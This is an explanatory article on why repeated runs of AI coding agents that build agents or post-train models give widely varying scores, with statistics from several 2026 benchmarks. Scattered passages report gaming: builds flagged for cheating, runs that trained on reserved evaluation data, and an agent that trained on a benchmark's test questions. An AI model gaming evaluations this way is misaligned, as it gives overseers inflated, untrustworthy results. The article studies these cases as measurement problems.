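# Variance in automated AI research: why repeated runs of the same agent-building process give different results

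## How an AI agent builds another system, and where chance enters

Automated AI research means using AI models to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, such as proposing a design, writing the code, testing it and improving it. In one common form, an AI agent receives a goal, a budget and some tools, and has to deliver a working system, which may itself be another AI agent. Repeated attempts at the same job, with the same model, instructions and budget, can produce very different systems, some good and some useless. Variance, the statistical measure of this spread, matters when inferring an agent's ability from a score, because many evaluations of coding agents report only one or a few attempts per task (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026).

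A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes a coding agent inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the surrounding program that controls what the model reads, gives it tools and determines whether it keeps working. The builder is the agent that does the building (some papers write "meta-agent"). The artifact is the finished system it produces, which can be an agent, a training recipe for a model or an ordinary program. A run is one complete build from a fixed starting point.

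### One build, step by step

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes the full instruction file that a builder receives for a mathematics task. The goal is the highest possible accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The builder has twelve hours to write a program that answers the problems by calling a small language model, Qwen3-8B. The rules forbid any other model. The file suggests techniques, such as asking the small model to reason step by step or sampling several solutions and taking a vote, and advises starting with something simple.

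The builder starts in a nearly empty workspace, a folder containing a description of the small model, some helper code for calling it, and a template with one function to fill in. That function takes a list of problems and a time limit and returns a list of answers. The builder decides how the function produces those answers.

The builder writes a first design and submits it to an evaluation service, which runs the program on the development set, here 60 problems from the 2022 and 2023 contests. The service returns the overall accuracy and a mark for each problem. The builder can also ask for a score on only the first few problems, which is faster but gives a rougher estimate. It then edits the program and tests again, as often as the twelve hours allow. It can choose when to test and can stop before the time runs out.

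When the building phase ends, the artifact is whatever program sits in the designated file. An automatic verifier runs it on the held-out test set, 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests, and records the score. The access code for these problems enters the system only at this stage, so the builder cannot practise on them. In symbols, the builder is looking for

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A}\ \text{Score}(A, D_{\text{test}})$$

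within its limits of time and model use, where $A$ ranges over all the programs it could write. But it never sees $D_{\text{test}}$, and has to steer by the score on the development set instead.

The builder has a lot of freedom in the middle of this process. In a version of the task where the artifact must repair bugs in real software, one builder running on Claude Opus 4.7 produced an agent that picks the names of functions and classes out of a bug report and searches the code for them before it first calls its model. The agent also refuses to edit test files and checks its own changes for syntax errors before it finishes. Lu and colleagues say the builder made these choices by itself. A second run would have no particular reason to make all of them again.

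*AgentSWE* (2026), another test of coding agents as builders, includes tasks in which the builder starts with a working agent and has to improve it, rather than build one from scratch.

### From a fixed loop to general coding agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named this line of work and introduced an early method for it. The paper treats designing an agent as a search with three parts: a space of designs that the search can express, a procedure for exploring that space, and a function that scores each candidate. In most earlier attempts, a model rewrote only an agent's prompts. Hu and colleagues let the model write the whole agent as code, arguing that a general programming language can express any design.

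Meta Agent Search runs a model inside a fixed loop. The model supplies the ideas and the code, while the order of the steps and the maximum number of attempts never change. The loop keeps an archive of every agent so far with its score, starting with several well-known hand-made designs. In each round, a program sends GPT-4o the archive, a small code framework and a request for an "interestingly new" agent. The model replies with an idea, a name and the code of one function. The program then has the model review its proposal twice, for novelty and for mistakes, and runs the new agent on a set of validation questions, which serve as the development set. If the code crashes, the program sends the model the error message, and the model gets up to five chances to repair the code. The program then adds the agent and its score to the archive. The search stops after 25 rounds on a set of visual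 logic puzzles and after 30 rounds on the other tasks.

The resulting agents ran on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. The best one scored 79.4 on a reading comprehension test, against 65.8 for the best hand-made design, and another reached 53.4% on school mathematics, against 39.0%. On general knowledge and science, the gains were only 3.7 and 3.0 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points on each figure. These margins come from the test results of finished agents, so they reflect how precisely Hu and colleagues measured the agent they had found and don't indicate how good an agent a second search would find.

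In a side experiment in the same paper, Hu and colleagues ran the search with an empty archive, without the hand-made designs. Reading comprehension fell to 73.9, but mathematics rose to 67.5%. They suggest that the model explored more widely without templates, which may be right. But the paper gives only one figure for each condition, so a lucky search could also explain the 14.1-point gap between the two mathematics searches, which is nearly as large as the headline gain of 14.4 points over hand-made agents. Each run cost about 300 US dollars, or about 500 on the logic puzzles, so repeating the searches would have been expensive.

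In 2025, researchers let the search change the builder itself. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) pointed out in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that the builder in the 2024 design stays the same however good the agents it builds become. In their system, the best agent in the archive becomes the next builder and edits its own code. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of roughly $7,000, the share of tasks it solved in a sample of 50 real software repairs rose from 17% to 53%. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a related system that keeps many self-modifying agents in the archive and lets several lines of descent continue. Its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed, and the agents could not change them. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), also covers agents that rewrite their own tools in the middle of a task.

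By 2026 the outer loop controlled less of the process. *Meta-Harness* (2026) still has an outer loop that proposes, evaluates and logs new harnesses, but it gives a general coding agent access to the earlier code and execution records and lets the agent decide what went wrong and what to edit. The paper's stated reason is that such a method improves whenever coding agents do. The mathematics task above has almost no outer loop beyond a time limit. This change probably affects variance. Meta Agent Search guaranteed 25 or 30 scored designs, whereas a general coding agent decides how many designs to try and how carefully to test them, so two runs can differ in those decisions as well as in the designs.

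### Mean, standard deviation and best-of-k

Suppose that one builder completes five runs on the same task and that its artifacts score 60, 55, 50, 50 and 10 out of 100. (The numbers are invented.) The mean is their sum divided by five, which is 45. The standard deviation, or SD, expresses how far a typical run lies from the mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of each run, $\bar{x}$ the mean and $n$ the number of runs. The squared distances from the mean of 45 are 225, 100, 25, 25 and 1,225, which add up to 1,600. Dividing by four gives a variance of 400 and an SD of 20. Most of the variance comes from the one failed run, without which the mean would be about 54 and the SD about 5. An SD of 20 can describe a builder that is mildly erratic every time or one that is usually steady but occasionally fails, and a reader needs the individual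 scores to tell which.

Best-of-k means running k times and keeping the highest score. With these five runs, the score rises with k even though the builder stays the same: a single run averages 45, best-of-2 averages 55.5 over all possible pairs, best-of-3 averages 57.5 over all possible triples, and best-of-5 is 60.

Where a run either succeeds or fails, two related measures are common. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the formulas for a task on which $c$ of $m$ runs succeeded:

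$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If success in the example means 55 points or more, two of the five runs succeed. Pass@1 is then 40%, pass@2 is 70% and pass^2 is 10%. The 70% matters to someone who can try twice and keep the better artifact, and the 10% to someone who needs the builder to work every time.

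Experimenters can repeat the whole build, which yields a new artifact each time, or score one finished artifact again. The spread in true quality among artifacts from repeated builds is the between-run variance, while the variation in score when one artifact is given the same test again is scoring noise. A table with one score per run combines both sources of variation. *AgentSWE* explicitly separates repeated builds from repeated scoring. In *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for writing programs in a specialised business language, the three trials for programs that a model writes directly are three executions of one program, so they give no information about what the model would write on a second attempt.

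### Where chance enters

Chance can enter a build at any of these points, roughly in the order in which a run meets them:

- A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software normally draws one at random.
- The serving of the model adds variation even when the software always takes the most probable token. Rounding in the arithmetic, or the way a server groups requests, can tip a near-tie the other way.
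- The builder picks its first idea before it has any scores, and usually many ideas look reasonable.
- Development scores are noisy, so a builder may keep a change that did nothing or drop one that helped.
- At the end the builder has to choose which version to leave as the artifact. The version with the best development score may only have been lucky.
- If the build involves training a model, random seeds set the starting weights and the order of the data.
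- Time-outs and crashes can cut a run short before the builder has saved its best version. They can also hit the artifact during the final test and wipe out answers it had already found.
- An artifact that calls a language model draws random tokens of its own, and may score differently each time it takes the test.

### Why small differences can grow

Each token the model produces becomes part of its context, the history it uses to produce the next one, so a different word early in a build shifts the probabilities of everything after it. If the random choices were independent, many of their effects would average out over a long run.

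Bjarnason and colleagues measured where runs diverge in agents that repair software. For one model at its normal temperature setting, two runs on the same task typically diverged at the fifth token. With temperature at zero, which should make the model always choose the most probable token, they diverged at about the 56th. In one pair of zero-temperature runs, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the web framework Django and produced the same first 93 tokens both times. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, and eventually put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

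This is one striking pair, and different words often lead to the same result. Devstral-2, the strongest model in that study, solved 63.5% of the tasks in an average attempt and 49.1% in all five attempts (pass^5), so it consistently solved a large part of what it could solve, though not necessarily by the same route. The tasks were also single repairs, far shorter than a twelve-hour build.

In a longer build, chance effects also carry forward through the workspace. Suppose a change would raise true accuracy by three points. On 60 development problems, that is fewer than two extra correct answers, so bad luck on two problems is enough to hide it. The builder then discards the change, and every later version starts from code that lacks it. In another run, the same change passes its test and the next five ideas build on it. Meta Agent Search shows how later designs can benefit from ideas that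 are kept. In its third round on the logic puzzles, the model found a design that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs tended to reuse that pattern. The search's best agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well when it first appeared.

Robeyns and colleagues observed that early feature ideas in their system often led to later ones that were variations on the same theme, and that a poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, often made the suggestions that followed worse. They thought this might raise the variance between runs but did not measure the effect. Lu and colleagues likewise describe weak builders that committed early to a poor design and spent their remaining attempts on small repairs to it. Testing can help correct a poor start, since a low development score is a reason to start again.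 But the score is noisy, a fresh start uses up hours, and the builder makes the decision with a context full of its first idea.

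## Repeating the whole build: benchmarks in which agents build agents

The most direct way to measure the combined effect of these accidents is to have the builder start over several times and compare the agents it produces. Lu and colleagues ran three builds for every entry in the Meta-Agent Challenge (June 2026), 117 in all, and reported each score.

### Five domains, 39 configurations

The mathematics task described earlier is one of five domains. In the science domain, the artifact answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The 591 development questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, and the 198 test questions come from a different exam, GPQA Diamond. In competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), the artifact writes Python programs that must pass hidden tests, with 732 problems for development and 323 for the final score. In SWE-bench Verified, it repairs bugs in real software projects,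 with 250 tasks for development and 250 for the test. In Terminal-Bench, it carries out long jobs on a command line, such as installing packages or configuring a service.

In science and competitive programming, as in mathematics, the builder has 12 hours and the artifact uses a small model, Qwen3-8B. For SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the builder has 24 hours and the artifact uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Because every artifact in a domain uses the same model, differences in their scores come from the code the builder wrote around it, apart from scoring noise.

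A configuration is one builder working on one domain. Seven builders worked on each of the three 12-hour domains and nine on each of the two 24-hour domains, for a total of 39 configurations. The Claude models and the open-weight models (Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose weights anyone can download) ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Gemini CLI, so comparing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also means comparing different harnesses.

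### How far apart three builds can land

In 13 of the 39 configurations, or 33%, the SD of the three scores is above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the thirteen:

| Domain | Builder | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Kimi-K2.5 | 0.317 | 0.700 | 0.033 | 0.335 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.250 | 0.017 | 0.383 | 0.185 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.733 | 0.417 | 0.700 | 0.174 |
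| Science | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.565 | 0.585 | 0.000 | 0.332 |
| Science | MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.353 | 0.222 | 0.515 | 0.147 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.489 | 0.084 | 0.328 | 0.204 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.310 | 0.133 |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.168 | 0.500 | 0.068 | 0.226 |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.060 | 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.202 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.600 | 0.512 | 0.216 | 0.201 |
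| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0.400 | 0.124 | 0.444 | 0.173 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.420 | 0.220 | 0.480 | 0.136 |
| SWE-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.248 | 0.468 | 0.126 |

The three mathematics agents that Kimi-K2.5 built all used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, but solved 19, 42 and 2 of the 60 problems. A minimal hand-written agent that puts each question to Qwen3-8B in the standard way averages 44. Only five of the 21 mathematics builds, across all builders, scored higher than that. So a good deal of the spread seems to come from builds that made the small model perform worse than it does on its own, and less from some designs being more ingenious.

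In ten of the thirteen configurations, the lowest score is also further from the middle score than the highest is. The most extreme case is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on science, where two builds scored within 0.02 of each other and the third scored zero. GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench is an exception, with two poor builds and one decent one.

A builder can have a small SD because it fails every time. MiniMax-M2.7's three SWE-bench agents scored 0.000, 0.004 and 0.008, which is as consistent as any result in the benchmark. A model's consistency also seems to vary between tasks. Sonnet 4.6 produced a zero on science but had the highest and most consistent mathematics scores of any builder, at 0.767, 0.783 and 0.800.

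Six of the thirteen high-spread configurations are on SWE-bench, three on mathematics, two each on science and LiveCodeBench, and none on Terminal-Bench, where the largest SD is 0.073. The difference between SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench is odd because both had the same nine builders, the same 24 hours and the same Haiku 4.5 inside the artifact. Terminal-Bench's lower scores, which leave less room to fall, explain only part of the difference, because the median ratio of SD to mean is also lower there, at about 17% compared with 45% on SWE-bench.

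Differences between builders are therefore much easier to detect on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, the typical SD within a configuration is about 0.04, while the nine builders' averages have an SD of about 0.10. On SWE-bench the figures are 0.15 and 0.17, so results vary nearly as much between runs of one builder as between builders. Lu and colleagues do not explain the contrast. One possibility is that a plain loop around Haiku 4.5 already gets most of what that model can get on Terminal-Bench, so the scaffold's design matters less there. Even the established hand-made scaffolds average only 0.326 and 0.285 on that benchmark.

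### What the "human baselines" measure

Lu and colleagues compare these SDs with those of their "human baselines", which are at most 0.053, and conclude that the variance is more than evaluation noise. The comparison can't show that human designers are more consistent than AI builders, because the baselines (the minimal agent just mentioned and two established scaffolds, Terminus-2 and OpenHands) are all finished programs. The paper doesn't specify what a second or third baseline run consisted of, but its description fits only running the same program again. The experimenters did not have three engineers each spend 12 hours building an agent, so they did not measure how much human-built agents would vary, which might well be a lot.

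The baselines give a rough measure of scoring noise. On SWE-bench, the two scaffolds have SDs of 0.030 and 0.008, while the builders' median SD is 0.136, so most of the builders' spread must come from something other than the final test. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffolds' SDs are 0.019 and 0.053, and the builders' median is 0.036. Repeated builds by one builder therefore differ about as much as repeated tests of one scaffold, and the three scores provide little evidence that the artifacts differ in quality.

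### Rankings that depend on the draw

A laboratory that ran one build each with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find either model to be the better builder on SWE-bench. Over three builds each, Opus averages 0.443 and Sonnet 0.373. Pairing each Opus build with each Sonnet build gives nine possible comparisons. The Opus builds at 0.600 and 0.512 beat all three Sonnet builds (0.420, 0.220 and 0.480). The Opus build at 0.216 loses to all three, once by a single bug out of 250, so Sonnet wins three of the nine comparisons. The averages are also weak evidence that Opus is better, because the gap of 0.07 between them is about half its standard error (the typical error in a difference between two such averages).

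OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has a higher SWE-bench average than GPT-5.4 (0.293 against 0.245), but GPT-5.4 wins five of the nine pairings between their builds. Its best build beats all three of GPT-5.3-Codex's, and its two poor builds each beat GPT-5.3-Codex's worst. Which model is better therefore depends on whether we compare their averages or how often one model's build beats the other's, and three builds per model are too few to settle either comparison.

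Comparisons with the hand-made scaffolds are just as sensitive. Lu and colleagues report that only five of the 39 configurations beat the baseline average, and none of them on science or SWE-bench. But Opus 4.7's first two SWE-bench builds scored 0.640 and 0.652, above Terminus-2's average of 0.637, and the third scored 0.536, which lowered the mean to 0.609. A researcher who had only one of these three builds, picked at random, would have had a two-in-three chance of concluding that the AI had beaten the human engineers. Two of the five winning configurations won by far less than the spread between their own runs. Both used Opus 4.6, which scored 0.557 against 0.555 on LiveCodeBench and 0.744 against 0.733 on mathematics.

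Large differences between models remain clear despite this variation. For example, no draw from the table would put MiniMax-M2.7 ahead of Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench. An auditing agent flagged cheating attempts in five of the builds, but none of the attempts raised a test score, and Lu and colleagues kept those runs in the averages.

### What separated good builds from bad ones

The evaluation service logs every request, and Lu and colleagues extracted six features of each build from those logs: total running time, time until the first evaluation, number of evaluations, share of evaluations that succeeded, how early or late in the build the evaluations fell, and the average interval between them. They subtracted each domain's average so that they could analyze hard and easy domains together, then compared each feature with the final score. The two strongest predictors were the average interval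 between evaluations and total running time, and builds with higher values of either scored higher. The number of evaluations had little predictive value, though it would be expected to matter most if builds improved by simple trial and error.

Lu and colleagues interpret the correlations to mean that successful builders think longer between tests and use the scorer sparingly. They may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Subtracting the domain average does not remove differences between models, so if strong models tend to work longer, running time will correlate with score even if working longer doesn't improve any model's results. Long intervals could also be a by-product of a good design, since an agent that samples many answers to each problem takes longer to test. Some of the evidence in the same paper also conflicts with their interpretation. Opus 4.7 finished its Terminal-Bench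 builds in 46% less time than Opus 4.6 and scored 0.393 against 0.262. All three of Opus 4.6's SWE-bench builds used their full 24 hours, including the one that scored 0.216.

Reading the artifacts showed that the best ones look alike. In mathematics, science and competitive programming, they generate several answers in parallel and take a majority vote, vary the prompt so that the answers don't all repeat one mistake, run code where it helps, and adjust their effort to the time left. None of the top artifacts used the elaborate tree searches or planner-and-worker arrangements common in the research literature. The best SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench artifacts are short loops that use a few tools and include one reminder to check the work before finishing.

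The mathematics instruction file suggests voting, so every mathematics builder had the main idea from the start. The weak builds had other problems. Some builders made a minimal version and explored no further. Others got stuck with a poor early design, as described above, a pattern other researchers have since tested in experiments.

Time limits caused the most abrupt failures. Builders rarely checked how much time they had left, and many ran out in the middle of their work. The agents they built often ignored time limits too. Several scored zero because they kept all their answers in memory until the end and lost them when the final test reached its time limit. Saving answers along the way is routine programming, but an agent with an excellent method can score zero without it and rank below a mediocre agent that does it. A table of final scores doesn't show why.

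### Fifty-two identical runs

Three builds can show that results vary, but not much about how they are distributed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026) instead uses a single task and 52 runs of each builder. Each run produces a program that trains a prediction model, so it is far easier to repeat than a 24-hour agent build.

The builder receives a working script that trains an XGBoost classifier, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The data include eight facts about each flight, such as carrier, route and departure time. The builder may rewrite the script in any way the task's data rules allow, and may test its versions up to 40 times on 100,000 flights from 2006. The final score comes from a million other 2006 flights that no builder sees. The measure is AUC, the probability that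 the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the starting script scores 0.7148.

In the main study, the experimenters ran three open harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) on each of two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. They kept the data, instructions, budget and type of machine the same, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for 312 runs in total. The six average scores lie between 0.7361 and 0.7456, a range of 0.0095. The median SD within a pairing is 0.0107, so repeating the same build moved the score about as much as switching to any of the other five pairings would on average. Very little of the variation between repeats comes from the scoring, since the test set is very large and retraining with a finished script changed the score by only about 0.0002.

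The distribution looks quite unlike that of the Meta-Agent Challenge. Leaving out ten runs that broke the rules, 90% of single attempts fall between 0.7220 and 0.7587, around a median of 0.7412, with tails of similar length on both sides. All 302 of those scripts beat the starting script, though the weakest did so by only 0.0007. The most likely reason for the difference is that these builders start with a working program and can return something close to it even if their ideas are bad, while a builder that starts with an empty template can end with nothing.

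The ten rule-breaking runs include the seven highest scores in the study, and removing them lowers the best result from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Five trained on labelled data that the rules reserved for evaluation, and five let the model use statistics from the batch of flights it was scoring. An experimenter who drew three runs at random from the 312 would miss all ten about 91% of the time, and otherwise might well report one of them as the best result.

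Three runs would also often have given the wrong ranking. For every two pairings that share a model, the experimenters compared the average of each possible set of three rule-abiding runs from one with that of each such set from the other. The pairing with the lower true average came out ahead in 28 to 44% of these comparisons, where a coin toss would give 50%. The same experimenters had earlier studied six harnesses on six model services, with three runs each. On four of the six services, the gap between the best and worst harness was about as large as the gap between the best and worst run of a single harness.

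To estimate how many runs a reliable comparison would need, the paper uses a standard approximation. With an SD of $s$ and a true gap of $d$ between two builders, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if each builder has about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. For the widest gap among the six pairings, this gives $16 \times (0.0107/0.0095)^2$, or about 20 runs each. For the widest gap between two harnesses on the same DeepSeek model, 0.0053, it gives about 66. Both gaps are the largest that the experimenters happened to find, which flatters them, so a comparison planned in advance would probably need more.

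A further 156 runs tested a change that ought to matter, replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of seven standard errors, so the gain is almost certainly real. Yet if each model is run only once, the smaller one still scores higher 28% of the time. The average gain was 0.0152 with the pi harness, but only 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode. A team that tested the upgrade in one harness, even with dozens of runs, could not safely assume the same gain in another.

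Three runs are enough for some purposes. The average improvement over the starting script is about 2.7 SDs, so even a single run will nearly always show that the builder helped. Someone who only wants a good script can run the build three times, reject any scripts that break the rules, and keep the one with the best development score. This raises the median result from 0.7412 to 0.7493. Ten runs raise it to 0.7548, and they lift the fifth percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

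Among the study's runs with the same model and harness, those that used more computing time on training and testing tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The Meta-Agent Challenge's link between running time and score is therefore probably not just a matter of strong models working longer. The number of models a run trained had almost no correlation with its score (0.09), much like the number of evaluations in the Meta-Agent Challenge. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their computing budget still performed all 40 tests, but with methods that needed less computing. It is unknown whether forcing those runs to use more would have helped, since a builder whose search is going well has a reason to try methods that need more computing.

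How much the runs differ also depends partly on the test. The experimenters retrained the finished scripts and applied them to a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the starting script was only a third as large, and the median SD within a pairing fell from 0.0107 to 0.0060. Within a pairing, scripts' ranks on 2006 and 2007 flights had a correlation of only 0.38. Much of what made one run better than another was specific to the year the builders had practised on. The spread between the pairings' averages also shrank, to 0.0021, and was still smaller than the spread within pairings.

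All these results come from one task on open-weight models. The builders used those models through commercial services that may have changed between runs, so the measured variation may include the effects of those changes. Anyone who uses a hosted model faces the same uncertainty.

### Repeats with newer models

*AgentSWE* (October 2026) also tests agents that build agents, with newer models. Its main results use one build per task, but on each of eight tasks, three builders made three builds each, all in the Codex harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had to extend DeepTutor, an existing tutoring agent, and its three versions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to create an agent that repairs software, and its three versions scored 0.0, 33.3 and 56.8. The SDs are about 33 and 29 points, close to the largest in the Meta-Agent Challenge, so at least on these tasks, builds by newer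 models still vary widely. Part of the spread may be scoring noise, since each score is based on only six test cases, graded by a language model.

The repeats also show how misleading a single build can be. In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.0 on extending an agent that writes software documentation, but three further builds, apparently under the same settings, averaged 22.8. The paper's finding that the choice of harness matters is open to similar doubt. GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on building a document-translation agent in Codex and 42.8 in the OpenCode harness, with one build in each. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built the same agent three times in Codex, its scores had an SD of 14.2. If GPT-5.5's scores vary about as much, two builds in the same harness would often differ by 20 points.

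Some small experiments in the paper suggest that working conditions can change the spread and the average separately. On a slide-making task, an instruction to write extra test cases and run the agent from start to finish left the average nearly unchanged (29.6 before, 31.2 after), while the SD fell from 12.6 to 4.5. On the document-translation task, going from two development examples to four left the average near 34 and raised the SD from 6.0 to 28.8. With three builds per condition, an SD is a very rough estimate, and either change could be luck. The first experiment would be worth repeating on a larger scale, because an instruction takes almost no effort to add and the 52-run study suggests that most of the value of extra attempts comes from avoiding bad ones.

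A user can avoid the bad builds only if the development score is a good guide to the final one. On the flight task, the two scores rank the runs within a pairing in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. In *AgentSWE*, a builder that creates or extends an agent gets two development examples. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at a database agent reached 99 on those examples but scored 11.0 and 6.5 on the hidden cases, so a user could not have chosen between them by development score.

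## Repeated runs of machine-learning and scientific research tasks

A builder can also train a language model, improve a published scientific model, or run experiments to answer a research question. Even with the same AI model, the results of repeated runs of these tasks sometimes differ as widely as the builds in the Meta-Agent Challenge and sometimes agree to within a percentage point.

### Post-training a language model

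A base model, the initial result of training on large amounts of text, mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to post-train a small base model for one test. It covers all 28 pairings of four base models with seven tests. The agent may search the web for data and methods but gets no starter code, and its artifact is the trained model.

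Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents, mostly in their makers' own harnesses, three times on each of the 28 pairings, and ran most other agents only once. One pass through all 28 costs up to about $840 for the GPU, plus $600 to $750 in charges for using Claude Opus 4.6.

The SD of an agent's overall score across the three passes ranges from 0.8 to 4.5 points out of 100, which matters because the scores are low and close together. Opus 4.6 leads with 23.2, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6), GPT-5.2 (21.4) and GPT-5.4 (20.2). The gap between first and fourth place is less than twice its standard error, so three passes are too few to establish the order of these four. Comparisons that rely on a single pass are even less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.3 in its only pass with the OpenCode harness and averaged 17.1 in Claude Code, which Rank and colleagues interpret as equivalence. But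 the SD in Claude Code is 4.5, so the two harnesses could easily differ by several points. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7 in OpenCode, a drop of nearly five times its SD that is much harder to attribute to chance.

The overall score is fairly steady because it combines 28 builds, in which good and bad luck partly cancel. The SDs on single tests are far larger. Opus 4.6 has an SD of 19.3 on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and 13.1 on writing short Python functions (HumanEval). The largest SDs are on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a software function with exactly the right arguments. GPT-5.1 Codex Max has a mean of 30.8 and an SD of 50.8 on this test. Since scores range from 0 to 100, one of its three scores must be close to 90 and the other two close to 1.5.

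The base models also score 1.5 on BFCL before any training. A build receives its base model's score if a judging model finds that the agent cheated, for instance by training on the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on BFCL's test questions, apparently because the public copy of the dataset stores them under the label "train". Some of its very large SD therefore probably comes from penalties rather than from differences in how well the agent trains models. The same applies to Opus 4.6 on HumanEval, where the judge raised eight flags across twelve builds.

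Ordinary misjudgments also produce large differences. Rank and colleagues describe a build in which Opus 4.5 had to improve a base model on HumanEval and began by training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then fixed a problem with a missing file, trained again on 30,000 examples and scored 37.3%. If it had started with the smaller dataset, it would have had several more hours to improve that score.

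Averages over many tasks can hide this kind of variation entirely. MLE-bench, an older test, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and Rank and colleagues cite later systems that reached medal level in up to 47% of them. A system could score 47% by reaching medal level in the same 35 or so competitions on every attempt, or in a different set of about 35 each time.

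### A strategy chosen before the first result

Runs of the same agent mostly use the same methods, even when their results differ widely. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,338 recorded builds from PostTrainBench. They separated strategy (the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages) from execution (everything else, such as settings, data formatting and repairs).

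The default strategy varies more by agent than by task. Claude Code began 71.9% of its builds by adjusting all of the model's weights to imitate example answers. OpenAI's Codex began 89.5% with a technique that needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. Agents then changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents execute reliably and are limited mainly by their failure to reconsider a strategy once they have committed to it.

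Most runs of an agent start with the same strategy, so much of the spread between them has to come from execution, such as which examples the agent selects or whether a training job finishes in time. But more than a quarter of the Claude Code builds began with some other strategy, and an agent that almost never switches will keep that initial difference to the end. Comparing the scores of builds with different starting strategies, for the same base model and test, would show how much of the spread comes from strategy and how much from execution.

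The claim of reliable execution also needs some qualification. Lim and colleagues counted a training experiment only if a command began to update the model's weights, and they found one in 900 of the 1,338 builds. About a third of the builds have no confirmed training. Many of these may come from weaker models, but failing to train anything is an obvious way to get a very low score.

In their own experiments, Lim and colleagues ran every setting three times on one base model. Working alone, Opus 4.6 averaged 64.7 on GSM8K with an SD of 9.6, and 32.0 on HumanEval with an SD of 10.4. They then gave the agent a journal for its results, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed each trained model. The averages rose to 77.3 and 62.8, and the SDs fell to 3.8 and 6.1. When they removed one of the three aids at a time, every SD was between those with no aids and those with all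 three, and a higher average always came with a lower SD. Better support may well make runs more consistent, but SDs from three runs are so imprecise that one would expect a less regular pattern even if the effect were real.

None of this help made the agent reconsider its strategy. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In another experiment, a person told the agent to switch strategies halfway through a run. Lim and colleagues compared the result with a branch in which the agent continued on its own from the same saved model with the same time remaining, so chance in the first half affected both branches equally. The instructed branch did better on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points, which shows that a single decision can change a score by more than the SD between complete runs.

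### What random seeds add

When the artifact is a trained model, its quality depends partly on the random seeds used in training. In post-training, the seeds usually set the order of the examples and the starting values of only the newly added weights. Running the same training script with two different seeds produces two different models, which usually get different scores.

Suppose repeated builds produce recipes whose true quality has an SD of $\sigma_{\text{build}}$, and retraining any one recipe moves the score with an SD of $\sigma_{\text{train}}$. If the experimenters train each recipe $m$ times and average the results, then, leaving scoring noise aside, the SD between runs is

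$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{build}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{m}}$$

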